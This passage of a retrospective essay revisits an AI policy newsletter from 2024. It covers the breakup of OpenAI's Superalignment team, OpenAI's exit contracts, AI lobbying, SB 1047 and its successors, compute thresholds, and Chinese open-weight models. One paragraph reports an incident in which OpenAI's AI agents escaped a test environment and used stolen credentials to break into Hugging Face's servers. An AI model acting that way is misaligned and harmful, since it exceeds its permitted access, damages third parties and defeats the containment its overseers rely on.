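Some people were glad to see the team go, for reasons unrelated to Altman. Its best-known work was on "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a weaker AI model supervises a stronger one, as people would one day have to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. The commentator Gallabytes thought this was a terrible way to frame the control of neural networks and hoped the resources would go to something better. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He did not expect such ideas to work on a distant "GPT-9", but he thought closing the team was bad business even for an investor who cared only about money, because the ideas could be very useful for GPT-5.

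Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the urgency. He wrote that nobody had even "a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat, and compared the team to someone in 1925 demanding safety rules for transatlantic jets. If he was right, preparing early would waste some research, but waiting could be disastrous if OpenAI's own forecast of "this decade" was correct.

Others doubted that OpenAI had ever been sincere. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, one person welcomed the resignations because they exposed the team as "safety-washing", or concern shown for appearances. Another replied that a company interested only in appearances would have courted politicians, few of whom had heard of the team, and would not have published niche policy research. The second commenter thought that rival factions had agreed on the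 team and that the safety faction had then lost power. This account seems better because it explains both why OpenAI made such a specific promise and why the team couldn't get OpenAI to keep it.

### Seven departures

The pattern of departures alarmed Mowshowitz more than the two resignations themselves. He counted seven safety researchers who had left within six months: Sutskever, Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Lowe. Half a year earlier, Leike had said the Superalignment team had about 20 people.

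The seven did not all belong to the team, and OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April for allegedly leaking confidential information, so these departures do not mean that a third of the team had resigned. Mowshowitz thought the breach sounded technical and harmless, but acknowledged that outsiders rarely learn what someone has leaked. Still, the losses among the team's leaders were heavy, and four of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left.

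He also asked three chatbots to rank the ten most important people in the history of OpenAI's work on AGI safety, and found that over 70% of those named had left. This is poor evidence, because a list of well-known past and present employees will favour people who have been around long enough to leave, and without similar lists for other companies nobody can say whether 70% is high.

### How the exit contracts worked

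Few of those who left had explained why, and on 17 May the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported a likely reason. "OpenAI: Exodus" reproduces her account of the contracts, which worked in stages:

1. A new employee accepted part of their pay as "profit participation units", a form of equity. For many people the units were worth more than the salary, and they could sell them only at events that OpenAI hosted.
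2. The joining papers required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days. Otherwise OpenAI would cancel all their units, including vested ones, which they had already earned.
3. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue over past disputes. When people actually left, they received a much longer document. It included a non-disparagement agreement that barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even on the basis of public information, and another clause forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed.
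4. Those who signed still depended on OpenAI, which could shut them out of the sales.

Companies often offer severance pay in exchange for silence, and some put such terms in the original job offer. OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned, to enforce terms they first saw when they were leaving. Piper found only one other major company, TikTok, that did something similar. Mowshowitz doubted that a court would enforce the contracts, but an employee could find out only by risking the money.

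Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign, although he believed this meant giving up units that made up 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise the company, though he still had to keep its secrets, and he told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership".

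Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the clause but should have, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that the company was already correcting its paperwork and that worried former employees could contact him. Mowshowitz did not believe that Altman had been unaware of the clause. He also pointed out that OpenAI's record of never taking back equity proved little, because a person close to the company knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign, so the company may never have had to carry out its threat.

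Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to release everybody from the agreements without making them ask, restore Kokotajlo's units and guarantee access to future sales. He also saw the affair as an argument for the whistleblower protections in SB 1047. Within days OpenAI did much of what he wanted. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those bound both sides. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers* (Burga, 2024) reports that in June a group of current and former employees of the two companies published a letter warning of the dangers of advanced AI.

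The contracts also make the farewells weaker evidence of what departing employees thought of OpenAI. Sutskever's praise for the company may have been sincere, but a departing employee who could lose equity had a strong reason to be polite. His stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters (2026).

### What happened to the people and the work

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to continue the same research, and Schulman followed in August. Sutskever announced his own company, Safe Superintelligence, on 19 June. By the time his deposition became public, the company had raised more than $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion. He told the lawyers that its purpose was "a new and different kind of research" and would not elaborate.

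OpenAI continued to create and disband teams. In October 2024 it disbanded a group that studied how ready the company and the world were for AGI, when the group's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. A month earlier it had created a "mission alignment" team to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company later broke up that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, while their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". These changes don't prove that OpenAI stopped doing safety research, which can continue inside other teams, as the company said in 2024 it would, but a separate team has a leader who can complain publicly if it doesn't get its compute.

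Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) explained that he accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. He sought $150 billion in damages. Sutskever testified on 11 May that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His distrust therefore dated to late 2022, well before he agreed to lead the Superalignment team. The court ruled against Musk, KQED reported. The ruling concerned his claims about the nonprofit and did not decide whether OpenAI had neglected safety or given the team too little compute.

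The dispute over safety staff resumed in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals followed an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate.

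Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had done it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The company replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

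OpenAI did not say what the three had done wrong, so outsiders are in much the same position as they were with Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. This time, though, the researchers immediately published a signed letter giving their side.

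## What did the issue argue about lobbying and regulation, and how has it held up?

By May 2024, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon had written at least three articles about the philanthropists funding AI safety work in Washington. Mowshowitz wrote in AI #64 that the articles portrayed effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of that money, as a billionaire-funded machine for capturing policy. Some of Mowshowitz's contacts thought the articles had turned people in Washington against the movement.

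In his new article, Bordelon reported that technology companies and investors were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict safety rules and get lawmakers to worry about China instead. IBM and Meta led this loose campaign, and Nvidia, smaller startups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch had joined it. Bordelon called this a change from the months when safety philanthropies had dominated the debate. Mowshowitz replied, "I for one am shocked." He found it absurd to suggest that the philanthropies had ever outspent the companies.

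### Who was spending more?

The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled in 2023, to 460, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 3,410 lobbyists, up from 1,552 the year before, but that figure counts people once for each client and represents only 2,136 individuals.

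These counts support Mowshowitz, but they don't compare the two sides' spending. They include any client with an interest in AI and leave out the fellowships and research grants that Bordelon's earlier articles were about. Nvidia, one of the wealthy newcomers Bordelon named, reported spending only $80,000 on registered lobbying in the third quarter of 2024, but $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. In the latter quarter, Meta spent $5.8 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $1 million each. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

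The companies said that they were educating Congress about a complicated technology and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. IBM's chief lobbyist told Bordelon that the philanthropies had been "scaring a lot of people". Quintin Pope, an AI researcher quoted in AI #64, thought it wrong to describe ordinary political participation as a conspiracy. He added that Nvidia might have good reasons to resist government-mandated back doors in its products.

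Mowshowitz agreed that the lobbying was ordinary. "The tiger is going tiger," he wrote, and he was not especially angry at Nvidia. He objected that reporters had treated the same behaviour as sinister when safety groups did it. He also noted that Google and OpenAI had spoken of accepting regulation but had spent nothing to bring it about.

He refused to believe the lobbyists' claim that they were winning, because they would say so whether or not it was true. That was sensible, but the claim was probably right. ABC News later found lawmakers as well as lobbyists calling the campaign a success, and they pointed to the lack of movement on any AI bill. (Congress fails to pass most bills, so the lobbyists can't take all the credit.)

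Some of the most effective lobbying costs almost nothing. In May 2026 David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as President Trump's AI adviser, called Trump to object to an executive order on AI, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Fortune (2026) reported that the signing was called off.

### What campaign money bought in 2026

AI #64 quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who said it was always absurd to think that safety advocates would outspend companies with so much to gain. By 2026 one of those companies, Anthropic, had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the safety side, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

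Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, competed in the midterm elections with Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its largest donors. Both networks work through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). AI companies and their backers had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026).

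The industry's groups got little for their money. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican in the South Carolina Senate race, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) called this the only competitive race the network had entered, and wrote that the industry's groups did poorly while safety groups "won big".

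The second half of that is too generous. The biggest fight of the cycle was a June primary in New York, where Public First, on the safety side, spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. The industry's Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against him, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry still ended up with a critic as the nominee. In November most Republicans backed by either network lost, probably more because it was a terrible year for Republicans than because of AI.

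Mowshowitz had also claimed that AI is very unpopular and that regulating it is very popular. The ballot measures are better evidence for that than the candidates' results, because people voted on the issue itself. Stan reported that voters opposed AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures, but many of them may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

### Uses, conduct or models

AI #64 takes its categories of possible laws from Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump administration on AI. Ball distinguished rules about what people use AI for, rules about how people behave regardless of the tools they use, and rules for the most capable models.

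The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates how AI is used. For example, it bans systems that infer people's emotions from their faces or voices at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI had just demonstrated that GPT-4o could read emotions, and Ball pointed out that this harmless and useful ability would be illegal in many workplaces and classrooms. The model itself stayed legal, but employers could not use it to monitor the mood of staff, and tutoring programs could not use it to detect frustration in a pupil's voice. Mowshowitz agreed with Ball that the rule was "super dumb", but he thought the EU "actively wanted this result" and had not overlooked anything.

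Ball preferred to regulate conduct. Using a cloned voice to persuade a pensioner to send money is fraud, just as it would be if a human impersonator made the call. He argued that existing law already covers most of the behaviour people want to prevent, so legislators need only update it where it is too burdensome or where AI makes a new crime possible. In his view, this spares them from having to predict every future use of AI and keeps them from accidentally banning good ones.

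SB 1047 regulated models by placing duties on a developer based on what its model might be able to do, before anyone had misused it.

Mowshowitz wanted light conduct rules for existing AI and model rules for sufficiently advanced frontier systems. He thought use rules might well be worse than no rules. He objected to relying on conduct rules alone because they work by threatening punishment. A fraudster can go to prison, but if an AI system causes a catastrophe or takes control, there may be no court left to punish anybody. He wrote that a government that lets much more capable entities come into existence and only forbids bad outcomes would one day discover that it was "no longer the sovereign".

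The best defense of Ball's position is that fear of punishment also makes companies careful in advance. But this works much less well when the damage far exceeds what the company is worth, because its losses stop at bankruptcy and others bear the rest. So the disagreement is mainly about whether AI could cause harm on that scale. Ball could accept Mowshowitz's logic and still think systems that dangerous are too far off to legislate for.

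Mowshowitz also rejected two alternatives to rules on AI models. The economist Noah Smith wanted to guard the points where AI could do harm, for instance by screening conversations with AI for dangerous requests. Mowshowitz replied that once capable models are widely available, this would mean watching every computer and phone. The second alternative was voluntary promises, which he thought looked weak. The leading companies had given the British government the impression that it could examine new models before release, and by his account only Google DeepMind had let it. He added that the others had not clearly broken an explicit promise, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had just withdrawn that accusation.

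### Which models should a law cover?

A law on frontier models has to say which models it means. SB 1047 used a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, that is, the additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. For most language models, a good estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta was then training a version of Llama 3 with about 400 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens:

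6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is roughly a third of the threshold. The method's main practical advantage is that a company can do this calculation before it starts training, whereas it can't test what a model can do until the model exists.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argued that 10²⁶ works fairly well for identifying models beyond the current cutting edge, which deserve a closer look because nobody knows yet what they can do. She said it "makes no sense" as a line between safe and extremely risky models. Mowshowitz thought she was "spot on", and said the only reasonable alternative he had heard was having no rule at all.

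A LessWrong commenter who had spent eight months building tests of whether AI could help someone make biological weapons expected compute thresholds to go out of date suddenly. The commenter proposed that the government instead pay scientists to write thousands of test questions, some of them classified, and require every company to submit its models for an automatic check. The check would be free and take minutes, and almost everyone would pass. The commenter admitted that good tests did not exist yet. Critics complained that the current ones measured book knowledge rather than laboratory skill. Testing that skill would mean filming staged experiments that go wrong and seeing whether a model could find the mistake.

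The prediction about thresholds came true within eight months. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens and activated only 37 billion of the parameters for each one, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In January 2025 it turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, that was only 130 days behind the best proprietary models, by the measure in Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Here is how these two models compare with the thresholds:

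| Law | Training compute | Further condition | Llama 3, 400 billion parameters | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed 2024) | over 10²⁶ | training cost over $100 million | not covered | not covered |
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025) | over 10²⁵ | none | covered | not covered |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | over 10²⁶ | annual revenue over $500 million for the main duties | not covered | not covered |

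Legislators have tried to make the compute thresholds less rigid. Under the EU act, crossing the 10²⁵ threshold creates a presumption of "systemic risk" that a company can contest, and the European Commission can add a model below it, for instance because the model has many users. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which matters more now that companies get much of their progress from reasoning. A California agency must also review the definitions every year.

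Toner's defence of compute thresholds holds up better after R1 than one might expect. R1 fell below every threshold, but it wasn't beyond the cutting edge, and larger models had already shown what a system of that ability could do. A threshold fails when the leading model turns out to be dangerous and somebody matches it a few months later with a tenth of the compute. Tests would catch that second model, which is a good reason to have both, using compute to decide whom to examine first.

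### SB 1047 and the cascade

The version of SB 1047 under discussion in May 2024 also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As training methods improved, smaller and cheaper models would reach that fixed level. Will Rinehart, writing in *The Dispatch*, feared a "cascade" in which the bill would gradually impose onerous duties on models and companies that its sponsors had never had in mind.

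Mowshowitz called Rinehart's analysis serious but thought it missed the limited duty exemption. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by giving reasonable assurance that its model lacked hazardous capabilities. One way to do so was to show that the model was no more capable than another that already had the exemption. For example, a large company might test its new model thoroughly and get the exemption. A startup that matched the model two years later, at a small fraction of the cost, could then qualify by running the usual benchmarks and pointing to the older model. The startup would still have to report serious safety incidents, but Mowshowitz thought nobody could reasonably object to that.

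This answers Rinehart only while the leading models are safe. If the large company's model has a hazardous capability, it gets no exemption, and a startup that catches up with it can't use that model to claim one. The cascade would then begin. Supporters of the bill could say that this was the purpose, since a dangerous model is a threat even if it was cheap to train, but a small company would then face duties written for a giant. The legislature later removed the problem by dropping the performance clause and covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

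Rinehart also argued that the bill might violate the First Amendment, because courts have treated computer code as speech, and that its rule requiring cloud companies to identify large customers might conflict with a federal privacy law. Mowshowitz answered that publishing code is expression but running it is not, and that a model's weights are just an array of numbers. He asked GPT-4o, which gave the bill an 80% chance of surviving the speech challenge and the customer rule a 60% chance of being struck down, though a chatbot's estimates are weak evidence here. He argued more persuasively that it would be better to lose such a case in 2025 than to have a different law struck down unexpectedly in 2028. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no court ever ruled on it.

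### What replaced it

Newsom objected that a law based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, which is an argument for regulating uses.

A year later to the day, he signed SB 53, which regulates models by size. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and not punish employees who warn of such dangers. Mowshowitz had wanted that last protection in SB 1047 after the controversy over OpenAI's exit contracts. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's requirements that developers be able to shut a model down completely and pay for outside audits. It mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing, while SB 1047 would have required them to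 take reasonable care.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul weakened it to bring it closer to SB 53 before signing it in December 2025. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in 2024 that such state laws would add up to an unworkable patchwork. Mowshowitz agreed that a good federal law overriding the states would be best, but didn't expect to get one. The industry then often asked Congress to override state laws without putting much in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In *AI #123*, Mowshowitz called the ban "insane" and dangerously close to passing. A second attempt, through the defence bill, failed that December, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits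 Wall in Congress* (2025). Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order.

### Did Congress act?

The day before AI #64 appeared, Chuck Schumer and three other senators published their report on AI policy. They called for $32 billion a year in spending on AI research and left most of the lawmaking to committees. Mowshowitz had only glanced at the report, but he saw more about "winning" and "innovation" than about preventing disaster. He concluded that Congress was unlikely to take "any other substantive action any time soon", let alone pass something like SB 1047. He thought this strengthened the case for California to go first.

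He was right for at least two and a half years. Congress had failed to regulate AI "in any meaningful way" by early 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). The clearest exception is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent. That is the sort of conduct rule Ball recommended. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the main bills on frontier AI, including the FRONTIER Act of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, were still pending in October 2026.

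The forecast may not hold much longer. Democrats won both houses in November, and Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. If the party wins the 56 Senate seats he thought possible, it would need only four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. The bill would still need Trump's signature. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party can't wait until 2028.

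Meanwhile, the government began to control frontier models without a law. When Anthropic built Mythos, a model with abilities relevant to national security, the White House intervened in its release. It had no specific authority to intervene and no set threshold for doing so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused. The Next Web (2026) reported that in late June 2026 the administration was letting Anthropic share Mythos 5 with over 100 approved companies while blocking another model, Fable 5, without explaining why. Ball described the arrangement as "informal, highly improvised" licensing, though he was glad that the White House had come to take AI safety seriously.

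This strengthens Mowshowitz's case for rules on AI models, though he didn't spell out the argument in 2024. Opponents of SB 1047 compared the bill with leaving developers alone. But once models became powerful enough to worry even a government friendly to the industry, developers without written rules would realistically face unwritten ones.

### Could China follow quickly?

Mowshowitz's worst mistake in this part of the issue was about China. The investor Vinod Khosla had written that publishing the weights of the best models was "really bad for national security". Mowshowitz thought this was obviously correct, because anyone, including the Chinese government, can download open weights. Josh Wolfe, another investor, replied that Khosla was only protecting his stake in OpenAI, and admitted that he himself had a stake in Hugging Face.

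Yann LeCun of Meta gave two better arguments. He suggested that powerful open models would get past China's internet censorship and destabilise the regime, and that Chinese scientists could in any case "fast follow" the West and innovate themselves. Mowshowitz replied to the first that China could modify an open model to censor it and then run a closed version. He answered the second with "Perhaps. I have yet to see evidence of this," and saw no good reason to make it easier for them.

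Some evidence was already available, since DeepSeek had released V2 ten days before the issue. Lambert's (2026) timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models* includes V2. The timeline lists only American and French models for 2023, and its first four entries for 2026 are all Chinese.

Raschka measured the gap by taking the day a company published a model's weights and looking back to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score:

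| Open-weight model | Country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | United States | 175 |

By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because the gap grows daily until the next release. It was still about three months ahead of Ergo, the best American open model.

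Other measures give a somewhat larger gap, though they also show China following quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about four months behind closed ones in September. As Raschka acknowledged, public scores also understate the lead of American companies that keep stronger models to themselves. Nor do scores directly measure how useful a model is. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

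LeCun was therefore right about Chinese ability, but that doesn't show that open weights were harmless in 2024. American open models may have helped Chinese laboratories in the early years, and closed ones may have helped too, since OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 of training on its models' answers. For now, there is much less reason to share Khosla's worry, because an American company that published a model as good as Ergo would be giving Chinese engineers something weaker than they can already download from Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes Kimi.
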